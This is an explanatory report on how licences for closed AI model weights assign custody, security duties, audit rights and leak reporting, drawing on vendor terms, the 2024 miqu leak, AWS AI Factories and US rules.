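# Custody duties, audit rights and remedies in licences for closed AI model weights

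## What does a closed-weight licence hand over, and who ends up holding the copy?

A closed-weight licence is a contract that lets a customer use an artificial-intelligence model that its developer keeps confidential. Most customers send text over the internet to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive only text in return. Some banks, hospitals, law firms and defence contractors cannot work that way, because the law or their own rules require them to keep certain data in their own buildings. A few developers therefore supply a copy of the model, their most closely held file, to run in a data centre or private cloud that the customer controls. The industry calls this on-premises deployment.

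A closed-weight licence hands over a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, and running the model means doing arithmetic on them. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Closed weights are those that a developer does not publish and treats as confidential. In this report, the vendor is the developer that owns and licenses them.

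A licence gives permission to use something without transferring ownership. The Client License Agreement of Cohere, a model developer in Toronto, is typical in this respect. Under the version last updated on 20 July 2026, Cohere's products are "licensed or made available to Client", not sold. The client may use them inside its own business but may not give that right to anyone else, and Cohere can revoke it. The vendor therefore still owns the weights after delivery, but someone else may have a copy of the file. Custody means practical control over that copy and responsibility for keeping it from others.

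A customer who returns or deletes a file of weights at the end of the contract may still have another copy, and the vendor cannot tell by examining the first one. This differs from warehousing, where the keeper no longer has the goods after returning them.

### How small the file is

The size of the file is the number of weights (engineers usually say parameters) multiplied by the space each one takes up. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, about the size of the Mistral AI model that leaked through a customer in early 2024. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes:

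70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB

A byte is eight bits, so the file is 1,120 gigabits. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is not unusual in a data centre, moves it in 112 seconds.

Engineers can also shrink the file by quantisation, which means rounding each number so that it needs fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up 35 GB, which fits on a memory stick and can be sent over the same line in 28 seconds. The model loses some accuracy, but often not enough to deter someone from using an unlicensed copy.

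These are best-case times, since real transfers run below a line's rated speed. The strongest closed models may also be far larger, though their vendors seldom disclose the size. But a model ten times the size would still need only about 19 minutes at two bytes per parameter. A well-run network would slow such a transfer down, or raise an alarm at 140 GB leaving the building. On-premises, though, the customer owns the network and decides whether to set up the alarm. Encryption and specialised hardware can make copying harder still, but they don't settle who is responsible for the copy, which depends mostly on who runs the machines.

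### The customer runs the model itself

In the simplest case, the customer installs and runs the model on its own computers. Mistral AI, a French developer that publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, covers this use "on Customer Infrastructure" in standard terms in force since 25 March 2026 (Mistral AI, 2026). Mistral AI recommends how to configure the machines, but the customer is "solely responsible" for the configuration and for fixing any problems with its infrastructure.

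The customer alone has custody here, because it has the building, the computers, the administrators and the file containing the weights. Mistral AI plainly expects the customer to hold that file, because the customer must report any suspected or actual unauthorised access to the products "or their weights". The vendor can ask for reports, send an auditor and demand the destruction of unauthorised copies, but because it doesn't control the machines, it relies on the customer to tell it about most of what happens to the file.

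### The customer buys through a reseller

Cohere's agreement covers a client that gets the product from another company, which the agreement calls the Partner. The Partner may supply Cohere's software directly or supply a product with the software already installed. The client pays the Partner on terms they negotiate, and the Partner provides technical support, but Cohere grants the licence directly to the client. The licence binds the client from the day the client agrees to it or first uses the product, whichever is earlier.

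Cohere's terms are similar to Mistral AI's on who holds the copy. Cohere defines a "Client Environment" as an on-premise or private cloud environment that the client owns or controls, and makes the client solely responsible for its security. A client could not easily argue that the reseller was supposed to look after the model once it was installed.

The Partner may also have custody of a copy for a time, because it delivers updates to the client and these may include new versions of the models. The Partner's duties to Cohere during that time depend on a contract between those two companies, and Cohere's agreement with the client would not settle them. If a file leaked and both the Partner and the client had handled it, Cohere would first have to work out which of them lost it.

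### A cloud company runs the model inside the customer's building

Mistral AI and Cohere both let the customer operate the model, but the best-known closed models are not supplied that way. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) states that proprietary systems "cannot ordinarily be deployed independently by enterprise customers". The Mistral AI and Cohere terms above show that this is too broad for the whole market, but it does describe Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose first on-premises offer gives the customer no access to the controls.

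In December 2026, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) that customers could for the first time run Claude in their own data centres. They do so through AI Factories, a product of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The customer supplies floor space and electricity, while AWS installs and operates the computers and keeps control of the software. An installation serves one customer or a group that the customer chooses, such as several agencies of one government. AWS's product page lists OpenAI's models alongside Claude, with the computing done entirely in the customer's data centre. The page does not specify which OpenAI models are included. This matters because OpenAI has published the weights of a few of its models, and nobody needs to guard those.

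The FAQ that AWS had online by June 2026, before Claude became part of the product, says that only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure and services. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude on-premises*, written for a German AI news site, that the customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance that operating staff must have. The FAQ says only that AWS "can" work this out with a customer for local personnel, so such an agreement may be optional.

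This changes custody less than the phrase "on-premises" suggests. Customers reach Claude in an AI Factory through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that also offers Claude from Amazon's own data centres. On Bedrock, AWS operates the systems that run the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, so AWS was presumably already keeping copies of Claude before December. In an AI Factory, the copy sits in somebody else's building, but AWS still keeps it. Each installation also remains connected to a parent AWS region for management, according to Business Quarter.

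The announcement covers Anthropic's side of the bargain in one line, where Amazon writes that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". This is roughly what one would expect if AWS is the custodian, since the vendor sets conditions and the company running the machines undertakes to meet them. The line does not specify the requirements or what AWS would owe if it broke them.

It is also unclear how much the customer promises Anthropic directly. When it launched AI Factories a year earlier, AWS (2025) advertised access to leading models "without negotiating separate contracts with individual model providers". Customers may still have to accept a provider's standard terms, but the advertisement suggests that they negotiate with AWS instead. If so, Anthropic's main claim after a leak would be against AWS, and AWS would have to pursue the customer.

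AWS still does not have full custody, because the customer controls access to the building. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*, an article for British IT teams, notes that AWS staff and the customer's staff will share a physical space, and advises customers to settle their rules on access, escorts and out-of-hours work. The advice is meant to protect the customer, but a vendor would care about the same rules because they help protect its weights from the customer's staff. If a customer's employee walked out with a storage device, the loss would involve both AWS, which runs the machine, and the customer, which runs the building. How they would divide it depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

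There may not be a customer in that position yet. Amazon names three organisations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian legal-technology company; and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Akbank is already using the system. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on, because a seller with a working installation would normally say so.

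### What the announcements leave out

Nearly everything in the launch material concerns the customer's data. Prompts and answers stay in the building, model providers have no access to them, and neither AWS nor the providers train on them. These promises protect the customer from AWS and Anthropic. The weights also need protection from the customer and anyone who gets into its building, but the public material barely covers this. Cornelißen checked the announcements against a list of questions and found no statement on who owns the weights in an AI Factory, and nothing to suggest that a customer may take them away. He also found no description of running the system without an outside connection, and no public price.

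The announcement's silence about ownership means little. Anthropic has no evident reason to give Claude away with a rack of servers, and an announcement written to win over banks will focus on the banks' concerns. It would be more useful to know what happens when the arrangement ends. KBY Technologies suggests that customers ask AWS what happens to their data and the hardware if they leave. Anthropic could ask the same about the copy of Claude on that hardware, and the answer would show whether AWS or the customer is the last to handle it.

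A vendor can limit its exposure before any contract begins by choosing which models to offer and where. This is one custody decision that outsiders can see. According to Cornelißen, the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available in AI Factories, while access to the Fable models depends on the country. The contractual tools that apply afterwards cannot undo a bad choice of model or location.

### What a licence can do, and how much of it is public

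Once someone else holds a copy, a licence can set duties, allow audits, end access and assign losses. Cohere makes the client responsible for the security of its environment. Mistral AI can audit on ten business days' notice and Cohere on ten days' notice, and both keep that right for a year after the contract ends. Cohere's client must remove the products within five days of termination. After a security incident, Mistral AI's customer must take the steps that Mistral AI reasonably asks for, at its own expense. These terms bind people and companies but cannot stop a file from crossing a network in two minutes, though they can give the person in charge of the network a reason to monitor it.

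Outsiders can't easily judge how well the four tools work in practice, because large customers' contracts are rarely public. The published texts are mostly standard terms that refer to unpublished documents. Mistral AI's terms apply where an order form allows on-premises use, and Cohere's client is also subject to whatever it agreed with the Partner. Mistral AI's text was evidently drafted as a template, because the clause on quarterly usage reports is in square brackets, which drafters use for wording they expect to change, and in places an old phrase and its replacement run together into one word.

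Licence terms can also change over time, so two customers running the same model on the same day may have different obligations. Cohere may amend its agreement by posting a new version on its website. A Mistral AI customer that objects to a harmful change can stay on the old terms until its current order ends or for twelve months after objecting, whichever comes first.

Published terms are best read as a vendor's opening position. A small client that accepts them by using the product is probably bound by them as they stand. A large bank has lawyers and leverage, so it would presumably negotiate limits on the vendor's right to enter its premises. The vendor might ask for stricter security in return, or for less if it badly wanted the sale, so the signed terms could be stricter or more lenient than the published ones. The evidence for Claude in AI Factories is weaker still, because it consists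 largely of announcements and product pages. KBY Technologies cautions its readers that a customer can't rely on what a launch announcement promises unless the signed contract promises it too.

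## What security and staffing duties does the customer accept?

A customer that takes a copy of closed weights promises to protect it, but vendors describe that promise very differently. Some publish no standard of care (the level of protection a contract requires). Others require the care that a careful person would take or that the customer normally takes, and Google lists specific precautions, including escorts for visitors. The wording determines whether everyday conduct, such as copying a file to a second machine, breaks the contract even if nothing leaks.

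### From no standard to a detailed list

Cohere's agreement makes the client solely responsible for its own environment but doesn't specify a level of security. The confidentiality clause, which also covers Cohere's products, requires that the client "will protect and keep confidential" what it receives, but it doesn't set a level of care either. Cohere could argue that any leak is a breach, however careful the client was. The client would answer that it promised only sensible precautions, because nobody can guarantee secrecy. Ontario law governs the agreement, and the text alone doesn't settle which reading is correct.

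Cohere sets a few firmer rules. The client must keep login credentials secure and may not let two people share one set. For North, Cohere's platform for AI agents, the client needs an environment that meets "minimum requirements", which Cohere supplies separately. These could include security measures, or they could mostly concern memory and processors.

The "Licensed Materials" section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers software, code, data and other works that a customer installs on its own systems. The customer may copy and use them but may not modify or redistribute them. The section sets no security standard, and it is unclear whether it covers weights. A file of weights fits the definition because it is data, but the customer may use Licensed Materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, which sounds more like connecting software than a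 model that runs on its own. If OpenAI supplies closed weights to customers, it probably covers their security in another document.

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force since 28 May, apply when a customer gets Mistral AI's models through a cloud company or a reseller. Some subscriptions include "Specific Access", which is Mistral AI's term for access to the weights. A customer with this access must treat the weights as "highly confidential" and protect them at least as strictly as its own confidential information of similar sensitivity. A general confidentiality clause also requires at least the care that a reasonable person would use. Mistral AI's additional terms for customer infrastructure contain neither clause, so a customer that buys directly would have to look for its standard of care in the main agreement.

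AI21 Labs' *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024) also requires the customer to protect confidential information as it protects similar information of its own, "but not less than reasonable care". AI21 Labs, a developer in Israel and the United States, expressly counts weights as part of its models. Its terms are a better guide to how vendors draft than to its current products. The European Open Source AI Index's *Jamba* page lists a newer AI21 model, released in January 2026, whose weights anyone can download under an open licence.

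Bioptimus, a Paris company, sells the pathology model H-optimus-1 through AWS's online software marketplace. Its *End User License Agreement* (2025) consists of AWS's standard contract for that marketplace and an amendment dated 15 December. The amendment's clause headed "Protection of Model Weights" mainly forbids attacks on the model. The buyer may not try to extract or reconstruct the weights, for example by probing the model's inputs and outputs, or let anyone else try. The ordinary duty to keep the product safe comes from the standard contract, which requires the care that "a prudent person" would take of similar information. AWS wrote that contract for all kinds of software, including software that the seller hosts, so it doesn't show by itself that a buyer of H-optimus-1 receives a readable file of weights.

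Google publishes the most detailed duties of this group in its terms for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of its cloud that runs on separate machines with no internet connection. The customer must give access only to its "Designated Persons", a reasonable number of employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service. Its digital precautions must include access controls and logs, limits on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls and intrusion detection. The customer must also have secured rooms, building surveillance, rules for registering and escorting guests, and a way to track who has custody of the machines and storage media. A customer that operates the software itself has 30 days to install each new release.

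The attention to rooms and storage devices makes sense for a system with no external network connection, because an intruder or a disloyal employee would probably have to carry the file out.

The June 2024 version (Google, 2024) already had the same list but no section on generative models. The current version has one, and Google doesn't rely on the list alone to protect these models. It offers the generative models on its agent platform only where Google operates the system. The customer sends requests through an interface and may not download any part of a model. So the vendor with the strictest published custody terms doesn't license its generative models under those terms, although the customer's physical duties still seem to apply to the machines that store the models.

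A large customer's signed contract could contain a longer list than Google's. Outsiders might be able to read one because companies listed on US stock exchanges file some important contracts with the US securities regulator, though they may remove confidential passages first. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta became public this way, with some passages removed. It covers cloud services rather than a licence to weights, but a weights licence filed under the same rules could easily be published without its security schedule.

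### One engineer and one laptop

Suppose an engineer at a bank copies a licensed model, compressed to 35 GB, to a company laptop to test it at home. The engineer means no harm, and nobody else has seen the file. Whether the bank has broken its contract depends on how the vendor worded the security duty.

Under a duty of own-information care, the bank must protect the vendor's model at least as well as it protects its own secrets. If it blocks staff from taking its fraud-detection models home but did not do the same for the vendor's model, it has breached the duty. If its engineers routinely carry such files around, the bank can reply that it treated the vendor's model no worse than its own. The vendor may not know about these habits when it signs, and it would need the bank's internal policies to prove a breach later. It also has to find something of similar sensitivity to compare, and many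 customers own nothing like a closed model. A hospital's most sensitive files are its patient records, but hundreds of nurses and doctors need to read those, and such wide access would be inappropriate for model weights.

Under a reasonable care standard, a customer cannot excuse carelessness by showing that it treats its own files the same way. A court would consider what a sensible organisation would have done with such a file, and would treat the bank's habits only as evidence. Leaving an unencrypted laptop on a train would probably fail the test. The result is much less clear if the laptop was encrypted and managed by the bank's security team, especially if the engineer's manager approved the copy. Few organisations outside the AI industry hold closed weights, so there is little common practice to compare with. The bank and the vendor could each hire an expert, and neither would know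 the answer until the court ruled. The advantage of this standard is that it can rise as practice improves, without anyone amending the contract.

Mistral AI and AI21 Labs combine the two duties, so their customers must meet whichever is stricter. The prudent-person test in the Bioptimus contract is closer to reasonable care. The standard is how a prudent person would protect their own secrets, so a careless customer can't defend itself by showing that it treats its own secrets just as carelessly.

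The answer is firmer under Google's list of named controls. If the engineer is not a Designated Person, the bank needed reasonable measures to stop that engineer from copying the model, and Google can ask what they were. If the engineer is a Designated Person, the rules on digital access may allow the copying. But the laptop now stores a Google model, so the bank must keep it in a secured room and track who has it. A laptop on a kitchen table is not in a secured room, so the bank is in breach even though nobody has stolen anything.

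Google's list also doesn't specify how many employees are a "reasonable number", how long the customer must keep its access logs or whether anyone has to read them. A bank could comply with much of the wording and still learn about the laptop months later.

If the licence limits where the copy can go, the vendor may not need to argue about whether the customer was careful. AI21 Labs lets the customer install a model only in the environment specified in the order. Google licenses software only for hardware it supplies and systems it has approved in writing. AWS's standard contract, which Bioptimus uses, bars copying except where the contract allows it. Each of these terms would probably prohibit the copy on the laptop. OpenAI's section, however, lists "local machines" among the places where a customer may install Licensed Materials, so if it covers weights, the engineer may have done nothing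 wrong. For this kind of mistake, a short clause naming the permitted machines protects the vendor better than a general promise to be careful.

### Who may have access

Google lets many people use the software but reserves access to the stored copy of the weights for Designated Persons. At a bank, for example, thousands of people could use the model while a handful of administrators control the machine that stores it. The other vendors mostly apply one rule to anyone who uses the product or sees confidential information.

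| Terms | People who may have access | Confidentiality undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, through a partner | Directors, employees and consultants, as far as the work requires | Written, and at least as strict as the vendor's terms |
| AI21 Labs | Employees, contractors and professional advisers who need access, including those of affiliates | Not materially weaker than the vendor's terms |
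| Bioptimus | Individuals who need to know | At least as protective as the contract |
| Google | A reasonable number of employees or agents who deploy or maintain the service | None in the security clause |
| Cohere | Employees and contractors, for the client's internal business | None |
| OpenAI, Licensed Materials | No rule about individuals | None in this section |

Contractors are the hardest group to fit into these rules, because many banks and hospitals pay another company to run their data centres. AWS's standard contract lets the buyer use contractors but makes it "directly liable" for what they do, as if the buyer had done it itself. AI21 Labs also holds the customer responsible for its users, and defines users to include contractors. Mistral AI's partner terms mention "consultants", but a firm that runs the whole server room may not count as one, so a cautious bank would get Mistral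 AI's written agreement before using such a firm. Cohere's licence lets contractors use the products, but its confidentiality clause allows disclosure only where the law compels it. Read literally, these terms let a contractor run the model but not learn anything confidential about it, which can't be what Cohere intended.

NVIDIA's (2024) evaluation licence for its Maxine software lets employees of the licensee and its subsidiaries use the material only "from your secure network", and makes the licensee responsible for any breach they commit. An engineer working from home would have to show that the home connection counts as part of that network.

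The bank can enforce a written undertaking against the engineer. But the engineer signs it with the bank, and Mistral AI's terms give no rights to outsiders, so the vendor depends largely on the bank to act. An ordinary employment contract may also be looser than the licence. The bank would then need new signatures from everyone with access, which is a good reason to keep that group small.

None of the access clauses in the table requires a background check. Vendors may be relying on banks and defence contractors to screen their own staff, as many do, but Cohere and Mistral AI also sell through resellers, whose customers could include small companies that check little more than a CV. The clauses also set no deadline for removing access when an employee changes jobs. A need-to-know rule implies that access should end, but a careless administrator can leave an old account open for months.

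The published licences also give the vendor no say over the nationality of the customer's administrators. Any nationality rules agreed for an AWS AI Factory apply to AWS's own staff and protect the customer.

Cohere instead restricts where its products are used. Its client may not access or use them from Belarus, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria, and Cohere can add places by notifying the client. If the engineer flew to Hong Kong and ran a Cohere model on the laptop there, the client would be in breach even if the disk was encrypted and stayed with the engineer. A Chinese citizen working in Toronto could use the same model without breaking this rule. Cohere separately bars the client from making the products available to people under sanctions, and export laws may further restrict who can receive a particular technology.

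### Limits on what the customer does with the model

A customer can take much of a model's value without copying its weights, by using its outputs to train another model to behave like it. This is called distillation. The new model may be somewhat worse but cheap to run, and it belongs to whoever trained it. Custody duties don't prevent distillation, so vendors also restrict how customers may use the model.

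Bioptimus sets the most exact terms for which models a buyer may train on its model's output. H-optimus-1 turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image's features. The buyer may train other models on these embeddings, such as a classifier or a model that estimates how long patients survive. Each of these models must do a specific task and must need H-optimus-1 to supply its input whenever it runs. A laboratory therefore can't use H-optimus-1 to train a replacement and stop paying. The buyer also gives up the standard contract's permission to reverse engineer where the law allows it, even to make H-optimus-1 work with other software.

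The amendment also bars clinical use. The buyer may not put the model into a medical device or let its output effectively drive decisions about patients without independent human validation, though research and drug discovery are allowed. Bioptimus says this is because no regulator has approved the model as a medical device. The ban may also help with custody, because a hospital that follows it has less reason to connect the model to the clinical systems most of its staff use.

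Cohere and AI21 Labs restrict competition more broadly. Cohere's client may not use the products to benefit a direct competitor, a category that includes any entity offering large language models for licence or sale. A telecoms company with a small language-model business could count as a competitor, even if it sees itself as a customer. AI21 Labs bars customers from using its technology to build competing products or train any other AI model. Google can suspend a service immediately if it suspects that a customer is using the service to develop a competing product.

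These clauses restrict products, not where staff may work later. An administrator who has managed a vendor's weights for two years could resign and join a rival developer the following week. The access clauses impose no waiting period, so the vendor would have to rely on the confidentiality undertaking, if the administrator signed one.

### What a fuller list would contain

Google's list would make it easier to find the engineer with the laptop, and its limits on external storage might prevent some copying. A vendor that wants to block the copying, or make the copy useless, would need to add controls that Google doesn't name.

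The licence could also require the customer to encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a separate device. An engineer who copied the 35 GB file could not use it without the key. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a determined administrator with full control of the machine may still be able to read them from memory.

A limit on outgoing data would help with network transfers. A machine that runs a language model has to receive questions and return text, and text is small. Suppose that the customer allows 1 GB a day to leave the machine. At about six bytes per English word, that is some 167 million words, enough for most offices. The 140 GB file from the previous section would need 140 days to get out, and the compressed version 35 days:

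140 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 140 days

35 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 35 days

Someone has to read the alerts during that time, or the customer would gain only a delay. The limit would also have to cover maintenance and backup connections, since an engineer with access to those could bypass it.

A customer could also require two administrators to approve any export of the file, so that one person can't take it alone. It could keep an inventory of copies, since backup software often duplicates whole disks automatically and a bank may have several copies of a model that nobody meant to make. Google comes close to requiring an inventory by having its customers track storage media, but it doesn't require them to count the copies on those media. A complete list of duties would also include background checks for administrators, a deadline for closing old accounts and regular tests in which someone tries to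 steal the file.

The published clauses from Mistral AI, AI21 Labs, Cohere and Bioptimus contain almost no such requirements for weights on the customer's machines. They are more specific about the vendor's duties to protect the customer's data. AI21 Labs promises to protect the customer's content with administrative, physical and technical safeguards, in line with its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, while the customer promises only reasonable care of the weights. AWS's standard contract has a similar imbalance when the seller hosts the product. Perhaps this is because business customers have spent years demanding protection for their data, while vendors have only recently begun handing over files this valuable.

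### The US government's storage conditions

In January 2025 the US government tried to write a list of security duties that vendors could use instead of writing their own. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added a new export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies needed a licence to export these weights, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, describes exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users that took certain security measures. The rule also set security conditions for storing certain advanced models in places where the weights were more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have them.

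For a customer in such a place, the conditions would have made a contractual promise of care a duty under public law. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing because it expected the policy reasons behind the rule to motivate the incoming Trump administration too. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies first had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

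The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reported for Reuters that the government gave no reason. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the official agenda, which described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a simpler one, so the weight controls might have survived in some form.

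On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, ruled on the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finishes rescinding it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, therefore advised its clients that no legally valid action exempted them from compliance. As of May 2026, the storage conditions were still law, but the government was not enforcing them.

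This matters for private licences because vendors require customers to obey export law. Cohere's client must comply with applicable export controls, including US controls, and Mistral AI's partner terms bar uses that violate export law. If the diffusion rule covered a vendor's model, the vendor could argue that a customer who ignored the rule had broken the contract, even if the government wasn't enforcing it. The customer would reply that it had relied on a public announcement. Whether the rule covers a particular Canadian or French model is a separate question.

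### Why a customer would resist

Negotiations over these clauses are private, so a customer's objections have to be inferred from the burdens the terms would impose. Duplicated work is probably a major objection. A bank already follows rules from its regulators, insurers and other suppliers. If it licenses models from three vendors and each sets its own requirements, it may have to run three sets of access reviews and custody records for machines in the same room. It would rather promise to protect the weights as it does its own secrets, because it already has the controls to do so.

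A customer would also worry about small failures, because a breach of Google's security section lets Google immediately suspend or terminate the customer's use of any or all of its models. Under this term, a hospital could lose a model that its staff use every day because of one unescorted visitor. Google would be unlikely to do that, but a careful lawyer would want the contract to limit the right to serious breaches. The lawyer would probably also object to the phrase "not limited to", because Google could argue that the list covers more than it names, which gives the customer less certainty than the list appears to offer.

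Some controls get in the way of ordinary operations. A rule that two administrators must approve each export could delay a repair at night. Google's 30-day deadline for installing a new release may clash with a bank's ban on software changes around the end of the financial year. Background checks and nationality limits could conflict with privacy or discrimination law, depending on the country. The customer might also have to replace an experienced contractor who didn't meet these requirements.

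Customers could fairly complain that vendors restrict the testing that good security depends on. Mistral AI's partner terms bar vulnerability and penetration testing of its products, and AI21 Labs has a similar ban. Penetration testing means hiring someone to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A bank could still test its own network and computers, but it could not attack the vendor's software on them without permission. Mistral AI also gives no warranty that using its products will be secure, and Cohere disclaims warranties of security. The customer could therefore have to protect the weights from leaking through flaws in vendor software that it had no right to test. It would have good grounds to ask for permission to test, or for an exception covering leaks that the vendor's software caused.

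A vendor can make stricter duties easier to accept by lowering the price, supplying locked-down machines or recognising security checks that the customer already performs. Some customers may even prefer a list of specific duties to a general promise of reasonable care, because under such a promise they may find out only in court whether they did enough. A bank with complete visitor logs and custody records can show that it did what Google's terms required.

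## How would a vendor learn of a leak and trace it to a customer?

A leaked copy of a model runs without contacting the vendor, so the vendor will probably learn of the leak only if the customer reports it or the copy appears in public, as a Mistral AI model did in January 2024.

### The miqu leak

On or about 28 January, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day, and that people soon noticed how well it performed. On one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. The upload page showed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral AI's models, which suggested where it came from. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for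 "MIstral QUantized". Others suspected that Mistral AI itself had leaked the model as a stunt.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Slashdot dates the post to 31 January. Mistral AI had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights Meta publishes, to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

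It took about three days to confirm the leak, and by then no one could control the model's spread. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page lists three quantised versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, or roughly three to six bits per parameter. Another user had already converted the model back to an unquantised format.

Mensch proposed an edit to the upload page with the comment "Might consider attribution", rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the model, and the page still listed the files ten months later. A takedown request might not have achieved much. When one user asked for the model's removal in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, another promised to upload it again.

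Mensch did not name the customer or explain how Mistral AI had identified it. The watermark may have identified the customer, but if every customer's copy carried the same one, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral AI's. Only a few customers had early access, so Mistral AI could also have asked each of them, or the employee could have confessed. The news reports mention no claim against the customer or the employee, but they appeared within days of the leak, and a later private settlement would probably have left no public record. The mild response is also a poor guide to how a vendor would respond to a leak of its best current model, since Mensch stressed that this one was old.

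A vendor can be slow to notice an intruder even when nobody has copied the weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to about 40 companies. The group got in through a third-party vendor's environment and had reportedly been using the model continuously since its release. Use of copied weights would be harder to detect, because a thief could run them on private computers without sending requests to anyone else's machines.

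### What the customer must report

Mistral AI's terms for customer infrastructure require the customer to report "suspected or actual" unauthorised access immediately, by email to the legal department. The notice must include at least the time, nature and impact of the incident, the product affected, and what the customer has done or proposes to do in response. Mistral AI's audit right lapses a year after the contract ends, but the duty to report has no end date, so a former customer that discovers an old leak years later must still report it.

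A bank that only suspects a leak may not know when it happened or what was taken, even though the notice must include these details. A careful bank would send what it knew that day and add the rest later, but a nervous one might use the required details as an excuse to investigate for a month first. Mistral AI could prevent this by setting a deadline in hours for a short first notice and allowing more time for the details.

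Mistral AI's partner-served clause on weights leaves out the word "suspected". Suppose the bank's engineer from the previous section leaves the laptop on a train, and the bank doesn't know whether anyone has opened the file of weights. Under the customer-infrastructure terms, the bank has to report as soon as it suspects that someone has. Under the partner-served clause, it could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

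The general confidentiality clause in the partner-served terms narrows this gap by requiring the customer to give prompt notice once it becomes aware of a security incident that "may result in" unauthorised disclosure or access. That wording probably covers the lost laptop. The customer must also cooperate in fixing the problem but, unlike the customer-infrastructure terms, the clause doesn't make it pay for every step Mistral AI reasonably requests.

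Cohere's client agreement has no clause requiring the client to report a leak. During an audit, the client must give Cohere the information it reasonably requests, but if Cohere doesn't ask, a client could read the agreement as letting it stay silent. The client's contract with its reseller might require a report. OpenAI's section on Licensed Materials doesn't require notice either, though the customer's main agreement might.

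These duties are only useful if the customer notices the leak. Neither of Mistral AI's clauses on weights mentions the customer's knowledge, so read literally, a customer breaks the contract by not reporting a theft it never noticed. A court might well decide that the duty starts when the customer finds out. The confidentiality clause sets that starting point, and for models that Mistral AI hosts itself, the *Additional Terms* (2025) require notice when the customer "detects" misuse of an account. Under either reading, Mistral AI would not hear about a theft the customer missed. To notice a copied file, the customer has to record who opens the weights and have someone review the logs, which neither set of terms requires.

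### Why a customer might stay quiet

A customer that notifies Mistral AI makes a dated, written admission that something went wrong. The customer may then have to pay to limit the damage. Under the partner-served terms, Mistral AI can suspend the customer's access if continued use could cause harm, and liability for a breach of confidentiality is not capped. Reporting within the hour does not reduce what the customer owes.

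A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of being traced. Suppose that reporting a leak would cost a bank €2 million. If it stays quiet and the vendor traces the copy anyway, the bank pays the same €2 million plus €500,000 for concealing the leak. On average, silence is cheaper if the chance of being traced is below 80%:

€2 million ÷ €2.5 million = 80%

If the vendor promised to halve the €2 million for customers that report promptly, silence would be cheaper only below 40%. The calculation leaves out the bank's reputation, its regulators and the honesty of its staff, all of which are reasons to report. It also treats the bank as one person. The engineer who lost the laptop may fear dismissal and tell nobody, and then the bank's managers never decide whether to report.

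### When the vendor has to tell a government

Developers of the largest models also have duties to report to governments, but the US state laws ignore most thefts of weights.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Unauthorised access to, or removal of, the weights is reportable on its own only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

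New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, covered the theft or accidental release of weights if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The Senate's text of the amending bill uses California's narrower injury test instead. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a revenue threshold of $500 million. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according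 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

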